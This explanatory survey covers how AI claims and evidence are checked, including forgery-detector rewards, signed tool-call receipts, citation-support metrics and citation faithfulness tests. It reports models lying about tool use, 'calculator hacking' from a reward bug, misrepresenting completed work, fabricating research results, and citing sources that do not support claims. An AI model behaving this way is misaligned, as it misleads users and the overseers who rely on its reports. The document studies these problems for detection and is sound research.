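A reward can also discourage padding by penalizing each bad item instead of length. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a model that detects AI-generated images. The model zooms in on suspicious regions, then gives a verdict of real or fake with a general remark about the whole image. For a fake, it can also list specific flaws, such as a garbled logo on a headset, each with a box and a description.

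To teach the system what counts as evidence, the team had three people review each proposed flaw in its training images. A flaw was valid if its description matched what was in the box and the problem was specific to AI generation. Smooth skin did not qualify, for example, because retouched photographs have it too. By majority vote, the reviewers accepted about 75% of the flaws that another AI model had proposed. The team used these votes to train an evidence verifier, which gives each item a score s between 0 and 1.

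An item that scores below 0.5 costs 1 point. An item at or above 0.5 earns (s − 0.5) / 0.5, which is at most 1. Every penalty counts, but on the positive side only the best item and half of the second best do. Some made-up cases show the effect:

| Verifier's scores for the submitted items | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Six items at 0.6 | 0.3 |

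A third acceptable item adds points only if it scores higher than one of the top two, and a rejected item cancels most of the gain. These points make up half of the evidence reward. The other half depends on overlap with the regions and wording in the reference annotations, so a third item can still raise the reward there.

The model can also list no flaws. A correct verdict earns 1 point by itself. If the model correctly calls an image fake but adds one rejected flaw that overlaps with nothing in the annotations, its total falls to 0.5. It therefore scores higher by giving only the verdict when it can't find a convincing flaw.

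Adding the evidence verifier to the reward raised the overlap between the model's boxes and the annotated regions from 0.252 to 0.311, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deng and colleagues also tested whether the evidence changes other models' judgments. Without help, Qwen3-VL-235B classified 24% of fake images as fake. Given a single item of evidence from Defake-o3, it classified the image as fake 64% of the time, compared with 26% for items from an earlier detector, FakeVLM. Every image in this test was fake, so the result can't show whether similar evidence would also lead Qwen3-VL-235B to classify a genuine photograph as fake.

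### Proving that nothing is wrong

When Defake-o3 labels an image real, it gives only a general remark, so readers have no specific region to check. It labeled 5.5% of the fakes as real on a test set with images from ten recent generators.

*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can crop an image or run any of 22 forensic tools. The tools check for traces such as uneven compression, unusual sensor noise or duplicated regions, and return heatmaps that highlight anything suspicious. Training rewards the detector for running at least one tool before it calls an image authentic, and rewards it further for correctly reading the heatmaps as normal.

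This is an incentive, not a strict requirement. Each of the two criteria counts for a third of a reasoning score, which is 25% of the reward, so failing one lowers the reward by about 0.08 out of 1. The credit for running a tool also resembles ARM-Thinker's bonus for trying one, because any of the 22 tools earns it when the image is authentic.

A clean result from one tool is weak evidence that an image is authentic, because it rules out only the edits that tool can detect. A single pasted object is enough to show that an image is a forgery, but to show that an image is authentic, the detector would have to rule out every kind of edit in every part of it. Tan and colleagues found that the most useful type of tool varies widely with the forgery. Compression tools were best for about 76% of the images in one training set and 1% in another.

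Suppose, for illustration, that half of all images are forged, and a tool flags 40% of forgeries and 5% of authentic images. If the tool flags an image, the chance that it is forged is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the image is authentic is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. A clean heatmap can therefore be weak evidence that an image is authentic, even if the tool really produced the heatmap and the model read it correctly. The evidence trail for an authentic verdict should list which tools ran and what kinds of forgery they can detect.

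The choice of tool matters for forged images too. The detector's F1 score, which balances missed forgeries against false alarms, averaged 78.5% across six benchmarks. A version without tools scored 75.1%, and one that used a random tool scored 72.6% because it treated irrelevant highlights as evidence.

Rewarding the reasoning mainly improved the evidence. Without that part of the reward, F1 fell by only 0.6 points, but the share of correct forgery verdicts with some fabricated evidence rose from 7.2% to 21.6%. These rates come from a sample of 200 images and cover only forgeries that the detector caught, so they do not show how often it misreads a heatmap when it calls an image authentic. The model that judged the explanations had also supplied the training reward, which could bias its ratings in the detector's favor, although they broadly agreed with those of three people on 50 of the images.

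## Is the cited evidence real, and does it support the claim?

Software can usually confirm that evidence is real by keeping its own record of what each tool returned. It is harder to check whether real evidence supports the sentence attached to it, and models often cite evidence that doesn't. In one study of AI-written research reports, almost every link from the leading models worked, but the linked page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

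### Tool use that never happened

A model can write "I searched the web and found three studies" whether or not it searched. The program that runs the tools keeps a separate log and adds an entry only when a tool call runs. If the model cannot write to this log, a person can use it to check the model's account.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes used its browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A log that recorded only browser use would seem to confirm the search, so a useful log also needs each call's input and output.

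The cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a December 2025 OpenAI post that the forum user Jayjader quotes. ARM-Thinker's bonus for trying a tool carries a similar risk.

The problem did not end with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues used a model to grade real ChatGPT conversations, and found these rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
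|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about one in 480 responses. The count includes responses that needed no tool, so part of the increase could come from heavier tool use. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, where false reports about tools might be more or less common. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners in June 2026. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's safety report "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

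### What a signed record proves

The simplest protection against invented evidence is to have the model cite records in a log by number, as SmartSnap's agents do. This is enough if the reader trusts whoever stores the log. If someone could alter the log before the reader sees it, the records also need signatures.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes one way to sign them. The program that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call, with the name of the tool, the time, and a fingerprint of the input and of the output. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The program then computes a signature from these items and a secret key:

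signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool name, input fingerprint, output fingerprint, time; secret key)

HMAC is a standard function for signing data with a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a tool call that did not happen.

Suppose a user asks for emails from Alice, the tool returns three, and the model reports five. The receipt also stores the number of results, so software can catch the mismatch. The signature formula does not include this number, although Basu writes that changing it would break the signature. A careful checker would recount the emails in the original output, which the fingerprint protects.

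If the model adds that Alice seems worried about a deadline, the receipt can show only that the emails exist. The system therefore instructs the model to label each claim as a direct reading of a tool output, an inference or another type. Models followed this instruction 85% to 92% of the time. A dishonest model could also label an inference as a direct reading.

In a test with 1,200 planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but the test had equal numbers of six kinds of error, and the detection rates for the six kinds average 87%.

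*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the signing key in a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so checking the log reveals whether anyone has edited or reordered the entries. The log also separates calls that succeeded from calls that failed, crashed or never ran. Only a successful call can support an agent's claim that "I sent the email".

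In Maxwell's own tests, the software used signatures to check receipts and rejected all 200 altered ones. Matching the agent's sentences to the receipts was harder, because the same action can be described in many ways. In 60 live runs, the software caught 25 of 26 replies with unsupported claims about actions, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies.

Who can check a signature also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four AI vendors and found that two offer such signatures. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. The vendor can use these signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the material, but outsiders can't verify them independently. A hospital in a dispute with its AI vendor would still have to rely on the vendor's word.

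A valid signature doesn't show that the tool was right. A signature on the nodule measurement, for example, would still be valid if the ruler also spanned a blood vessel. Neither Basu's system nor Maxwell's protects against a tool that returns false data. The model can also paraphrase a correct output misleadingly or draw a bad conclusion from it.

### Measuring support

To measure how well citations support an answer, researchers split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its citations and fetch the sources. A person or a judge model then decides whether the sources establish the claim. The choices at each step affect the score.

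*Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, has a judge model split each claim into parts while keeping every number, date and qualifier. If the sources support only some of the parts, the claim gets partial credit. For example, a source that gives only the number of patients supports just the first part of "The trial enrolled 400 patients and halved the death rate." A paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a plausible inference does not.

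If researchers score only cited claims, a model can raise its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited. *ReportBench* (2025) uses a model to list the cited statements in a report and, separately, the checkable factual claims that have no citation.

The result of a check also depends on which text the claim is compared with. Some research systems have several agents take notes and another write the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of the report with those notes and with a list of the sources the agents verified. This can help find the agent that introduced an error. But if a note misdescribes its source, a sentence can match the note and still be unsupported by the source.

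Two common measures are citation precision and citation recall:

- Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations
- Citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims that need support

Here is a made-up answer with five claims and six citations:

| Claim | Citations | Supporting citations | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | Yes |
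| C | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 0 | No |
| E | 0 | 0 | No |

Precision is 3/6, or 50%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the model deleted the three citations that support nothing, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. If it kept only the citation for claim A, precision would still be 100%, but recall would fall to 20%.

### Correct answers with incomplete citations

Some claims need more than one source. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date but cites only the second document, its answer is correct but its evidence is incomplete, which they call citation failure. If the model answers "1960", which no combination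 of the documents supports, they call it response failure.

The two failures need different remedies, but a score that covers all answers combines them. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore used questions with known answers and evidence. Each question came with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. They measured recall, the share of the required documents that the model cited, only where the model had answered correctly.

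Of the 18 models tested, all but the smallest did well when a single document was enough. GPT-5.2 found essentially all the evidence for these questions, and Llama 3.3 70B found about 98%. On questions that required two to four documents, GPT-5.2 found 87.0% of the evidence and Llama found 49.1%. The models tended to cite too little. When a correct answer lacks a document it needs, the reader has to find that document or give up on the answer.

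These questions came with all the documents needed to answer them. A research agent on the open web has to find its own sources and may cite dozens of pages in one report.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130 and had each write a report with web citations. A program extracted the citations, fetched the pages and checked whether each link worked. A judge model then assessed whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

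The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

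All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited working links more than 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but their scores for factual support ranged from 38.9% to 76.8%. The three open-weight models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

A reader who clicks a link and skims will therefore usually find a real page on the right topic. The reader has to look for the specific fact to notice that the page does not support the claim.

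The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so some of the failed claims may be true. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones can count as failures.

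Other studies report higher figures, which may be partly because their methods differ. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the source supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search.

### Why support fell as searching increased

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

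| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes an average fall of about 42%, meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%, so the models were still finding suitable pages.

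The paper's explanation is information overload. A model that has read many pages has more facts to keep apart and may cite the wrong page for a fact. This fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. A model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing the claims in advance and varying only the number of pages the model reads.

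The size of the fall is also uncertain. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each figure, and a report based on two tool calls probably has few. In the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, which is higher than its score in this second test at any limit of 10 or more calls. Still, both models got clearly worse overall, so extra searching does not guarantee better citations.

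### Claims supported by poor sources

Tests of support usually assume that the source is accurate, which is why raters accepted GopherCite's answer about Red Bull. *Dr.Credit* likewise instructs its judge model to ignore the source's authority.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) measured whether sources were credible separately from whether they supported the assistants' responses. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible sources on sensitive topics.

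Several citations can also come from a single source. News sites often reprint the same agency story, so three links may look like independent confirmation when only one reporter investigated. Maxwell's software tries to merge such copies by comparing their wording. It merged all the copies when about 15% of the words differed and 40% of them when about 30% differed. It merged none after moderate restructuring, so a copy rewritten that way would count as a separate source.

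### Claims made without checking

A model can also have the right tool and not use it. Bronder (2026) studied this in *Why Didn't It Check?* with small artificial tables. Each table listed five candidates, and the model had to say whether exactly one met certain conditions. One relevant entry was missing. Bronder told the model that a missing entry was unknown, not false, and the model could look it up with one tool call.

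Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gave a definite answer without the missing entry in 33 of 512 responses. In one of them, its reasoning included the point that the entry could change the result, but the model still treated the entry as a "no". Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, made the tool call in all 512 responses.

Bronder detected these claims without looking at the correct answers. A program tried every value the missing entry could have. If different values led to different correct answers, a definite answer was unsupported, even if it happened to be right. In a separate experiment, 21 of 64 answers were unsupported, and 11 of those were right by luck, so an accuracy test would have missed them.

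For the 33 unsupported answers, Bronder returned the model to the point where it had answered and supplied a tool output. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the output contradicted them and kept all 33 when the output supported them. An uninformative output of the same length and format changed none of them. The model could therefore use the evidence once it had it, and asking it to continue would not have been enough to change its answers.

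The study covers only two models and two kinds of artificial task, so the rate of 33 in 512 is weak evidence about ordinary use. The detection method also depends on a short list of possible values and a fixed rule for the correct answer. For a chest scan, a log can show that the model never called the measuring tool, but someone still has to decide which statements in the report require a measurement.

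## Do models use the passages they cite?

A model may cite a passage because the wording resembles its answer, whether or not the answer came from there. Researchers test for this by editing the passages and running the model again, though finding out where the answer itself came from is harder. In one 2026 experiment, researchers copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited. The model then cited that passage instead in about one in seven cases on two sets of questions.

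### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

In their Berlin example, the citation looks the same whether the model found the answer in the document or already knew it. Citation precision and recall are also the same, because they measure whether the document supports the answer. A reader can spot a problem only if the model cites a document that mentions Berlin without naming it as the capital, such as one that praises the city's nightlife.

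The definition implies two tests. In the first, someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, and the model should change its answer or get the answer some other way. In the second, someone adds an irrelevant document, and if the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Wallat and colleagues ran only the second test because they thought the first would require a better view of the model's internal workings.

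### Where the 57% figure comes from

Researchers tested Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere built to answer from retrieved documents. It answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. The team took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, pasted it onto the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. In one case, the phrase was "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The team pasted it into an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and Command R+ cited the article as a source for who played the part.

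| Where the phrase went | Cases | Model cited that passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 12% |
| A passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 476 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for another statement | 525 | 55% |

In one of three conditions, the model cited 57% of the planted passages. The paper's summary presents this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be quite different. The figure also leaves out reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. If those count as failed plantings, 57% becomes 273 of 702, or 39%. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, and in the *Rocky* case it kept its two original citations and added the Nixon article.

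In the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers. The model reproduced its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the planted passage, and in 30% to 43% when given the passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim. But the model's answers were also unstable, since it reproduced the statement less than half the time even with the original sources.

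### Planting four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Answer.** The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. **Plant.** A program takes four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer, choosing the four with the most letters. It adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
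3. **Rerun.** The model answers again with the same instructions. The program finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the edited passage.

One question asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him, which says that he played the part. Another of the five passages summarized a Batman cartoon. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the cartoon summary and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

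A count of such cases could mislead if the model would sometimes have cited the edited passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control in which nobody plants any words:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

On Natural Questions, one of four question sets, the citation moved to the planted passage in 52 of 371 cases. In the control, it did so in none:

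52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0% − 0% = 14.0 percentage points

The control had to be zero here. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because the researchers had set it to always choose its most likely next token. That answer did not cite the passage for this sentence.

Many deployed systems choose their words partly at random, which makes controlled tests harder. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) reran a search agent built on GPT-5.4 on the same input and found that 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular page changed. Anyone testing such an agent has to measure this variation before attributing a change in citations to an edit.

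### A rate of 90% that means nothing

In another variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the raw rates across the four question sets run from 79% to 90%. That looks like post-rationalization on a huge scale. But without any planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had picked them for being cited. On Natural Questions, the subtraction gives:

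58/69 − 69/69 = 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 percentage points

The planted words made the model cite the passage less often, if anything. The high raw rate came entirely from how the researchers chose the passages.

The same variant gives a sensible result if only citations attached to the original sentence count. The rate is then 9 of 69 with planted words and 0 of 69 without, a difference of 13.0 points. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the same statement, so this problem doesn't explain their 55%.

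### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training models to answer correctly improves their citations. They used Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the agents mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer, though it also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. The table shows how often planted words moved a citation.

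| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. This is to be expected with an outcome reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is correct.

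The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a drop of that size would have halved the base model's rate. The study could easily have missed a smaller but useful drop, such as from 14% to 10%.

Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searching and supplied five fixed passages, so that every model had the same evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore provide little evidence about how these agents cite pages they have found themselves.

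The rates also vary a lot between question sets, so a single figure such as "one in seven" doesn't describe a model in general. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, but the study doesn't show which difference matters.

### What a moved citation leaves open

The citation's move to the cartoon shows that matching words can determine where the model puts a citation. The model didn't necessarily answer from memory, though. It may have read Ledger's name in the article about him both times and then cited whichever passage had the closest wording.

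Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable reading, that citing the cartoon summary could have been a clumsy way of following the instructions. The model had been told to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the summary, which already mentioned the Joker, did contain some of the claim's words. The researchers did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the model relied on the passage either. The model could answer from memory, look for the passage that best supports the answer, and cite it despite the four stray words. So the true share of post-rationalized citations could be higher or lower than 14%.

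Other experiments suggest that answering and citing are partly separate. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, a 2026 audit of legal benchmarks, tested three models with an intervention that did not forbid citations. The share of answers citing a legal article fell from between 70.7% and 89.7% to about 5%, while each model's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran it on each question once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation rather than ending the sentence.

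Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although we would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

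When Van Dort and Heuss strengthened by 20% the parts of the model that favor citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were correct. But they tested only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. They also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing.

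Layout can also affect how often a model cites a page. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and made two versions of one page in each pair, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about 0.5 more citations per answer, though it was not clearly more likely to be cited at least once. Because both pages in a pair supported the fact, checking whether the cited page supports the claim would not reveal this effect.

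### Removing passages to find the source

Another kind of intervention test removes passages. If an answer depends on a sentence, the model should be less likely to give that answer without it. Removing sentences one at a time takes one run per sentence, which is slow for long documents.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random groups of sentences instead. For each group, they compute the probability p that the model would write the same statement from what is left. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

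log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>v<sub>d</sub>

Here v<sub>i</sub> is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is a constant. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the sentence's score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the statement. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

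Random removal also helps when a source repeats itself. Suppose a model writes that cacti have spines to protect them from animals, and two sentences in its source state this. Suppose also that the left side of the formula is 2 if at least one of these sentences is present and −2 if both are missing. Removing only one changes nothing, so a test that removes one sentence at a time would give both a score of 0. Random removal takes out both in about a quarter of the runs, and an ordinary fit then gives each a weight of 2. The formula identifies both sentences, although it wrongly predicts that removing just one would make a difference.

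Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement (reliance) from sources that support the statement. The distinction is useful when a model misreads a source. In an example from MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024), an assistant reads that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters and reports this figure for GPT-4o, a different model. Checking for support would turn up no source for the claim. ContextCite can identify the sentence about GPT-4, which shows how the error happened.

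The method needs dozens of extra runs per statement and access to the model's probabilities, which some systems don't provide. It can also work poorly on sentences that depend on each other, because removing one may change what another means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on 2024 models with up to 70 billion parameters, much weaker than current ones.

Removal tests also have a more basic limit, because they show whether a model needed a passage, and a model can use a passage it doesn't need. If someone removes the document that names Berlin as Germany's capital, a model that already knows the answer will still say Berlin. But if someone edits the document to say Bonn, the same model may answer Bonn, revealing an influence that the removal test missed.

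Questions written to require several passages have a similar problem. *REALHOP* (2026) reports a substantial gap between the passages annotated as necessary and those that models' answers depend on. Benchmarks built from such questions can therefore overstate how much models use the passages.

### Retrieved, cited and influential

A model may receive ten documents, cite two and draw on others that it never mentions. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, therefore record separately which documents a system retrieved, which it cited and which influenced its output. They remove one document at a time, run the model again and calculate:

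influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's wording + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both changes range from 0, for no difference, to 1, for no overlap. Each retrieved document then gets one of four labels. The table includes the number of documents with each label in the paper's worked example, a question about whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality.

| | High influence | Low influence |
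|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used (1) | "Hallucinated citation" (1) |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential (7) | Low influence (1) |

The model correctly answered that both men were American and, by the usual standards, cited exactly the right two documents. But seven documents it did not cite also seemed to affect the output.

These counts are weak evidence. The average influence in this example was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed the wording almost completely. The measure counts a rephrased answer as a changed one, even if both say "American". The cutoff for high influence is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents usually count as influential, however similar the scores are. Faizan and Alharthi measured influence only in this example, not across the 7,405 questions in their main test.

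The label "hallucinated citation" is also misleading, because the document exists and may fully support the claim. Still, it makes sense to keep the three records apart, because an auditor who sees only the citations cannot tell when an uncited document influenced the model.

### Does it matter if the source proves the claim?

One could object that it doesn't matter whether a model used the passage it cites, as long as the passage proves the claim. When ARM-Thinker cites page 5 for the zip code 89706, anyone can open page 5 and read the address. Readers can use the model like a search engine, without having to trust it. If the page shows that zip code, the answer is right whether the model read the page first or guessed and then found the page.

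The objection is correct for evidence that settles the matter by itself, and post-rationalization could even be an advantage there. If a model recalls from training that Berlin is Germany's capital and then finds a document that agrees, the claim has two sources. But the agreement supports the claim only if the model would also have reported a document that disagreed. A model that searches until it finds a match will appear to confirm its memory even when that memory is wrong.

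Much evidence supports a judgment without settling it. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and cites a late payment. The payment was late and counts against the applicant, but many people with one late payment get loans, so the reader has to trust that the model weighed it against everything else. If the model would have recommended refusal anyway because of the applicant's address, the late payment isn't the reason for the recommendation. Even if the applicant showed that the late payment was the bank's mistake, the recommendation would stay the same.

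Whether a model relies on its sources also matters when an auditor uses checked cases to predict unchecked ones. A random sample works well while conditions stay the same, even if the model doesn't read its sources. Suppose two models answer questions about official fees, and both cite the right pages. One reads the fee from the page and makes a mistake 5% of the time. The other recalls fees from training, and 5% of them have changed since. An auditor who checks a few hundred answers will find both models about 95% accurate. If the authority then revises 40% of its fees, regardless of which ones had changed before, the first model stays at 95% while the second falls to about 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. The auditor could not have predicted this drop from the sample alone, but could have done so with an intervention test that changed the fees on a few pages.

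*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judge models could tell if a cited document was still in force or had been replaced by a newer one. The judges could consult the publisher's record of replacements, and while the record was correct, they did nearly as well as a program that looked up the answer. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the judges missed many of the outdated documents, usually without mentioning the gap. They caught markedly more of these documents when they had only the texts. The judges would have scored very well in an audit that used only correct records.

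## Do models use the image crops they request?

Some models give the same answer whatever their crops show, while others depend heavily on their crops when the full image isn't enough to answer the question. In a 2025 test, showing two small models the wrong part of the image instead of the crops they requested lowered their accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. In a 2026 test with much smaller details, replacing the crops with black images cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 31% to 8%.

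Suppose a user asks what color a cart in a street scene is, and a model crops the image and answers "green". Researchers can check whether the cart is in the crop, whether the answer changes when they replace the crop, and whether the model describes the crop truthfully. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Much of the evidence comes from three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all built, like ARM-Thinker, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner call a zoom tool, while CodeV writes short Python programs that crop the image. Most of the tests use V*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. Some concern a single object, such as its color, and others concern the relative position of two objects. HR-Bench has similar questions about 4K or 8K images.

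### Does the crop show the object?

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o each crop with the question and asked whether any object from the question was clearly visible. A response passed if at least one of its crops clearly showed such an object. On V*, 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's passed. The rest had crops that didn't clearly show any of the objects, or had no crop at all.

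The table gives results for all questions, including those the models got wrong.

| Model | V*, correct | V*, correct with an object in a crop | HR-Bench 8K, correct | HR-Bench 8K, correct with an object in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

On the largest images, crops rarely showed what the question was about. Even for CodeV, which did best, fewer than one in five correct answers involved a crop that contained a relevant object.

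This test is also lenient. If the question is whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, a crop of the dog alone passes, although nobody could answer the question from it. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check that comes closer to testing whether the crops support the answer. They asked GPT-4o to answer the question using only the crops and their positions in the image. On V*, it answered correctly from 59.4% of DeepEyes's sets of crops and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Human annotators arrived at similar figures, 56.5% and 43.7%.

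The averages combine very different results for different types of question. DeepEyes's crops were enough to answer 85.4% of questions about one object but only 19.4% of questions about where objects were in relation to each other. Its crops covered less than 1% of the image on average, which is often too little to show two objects and the space between them.

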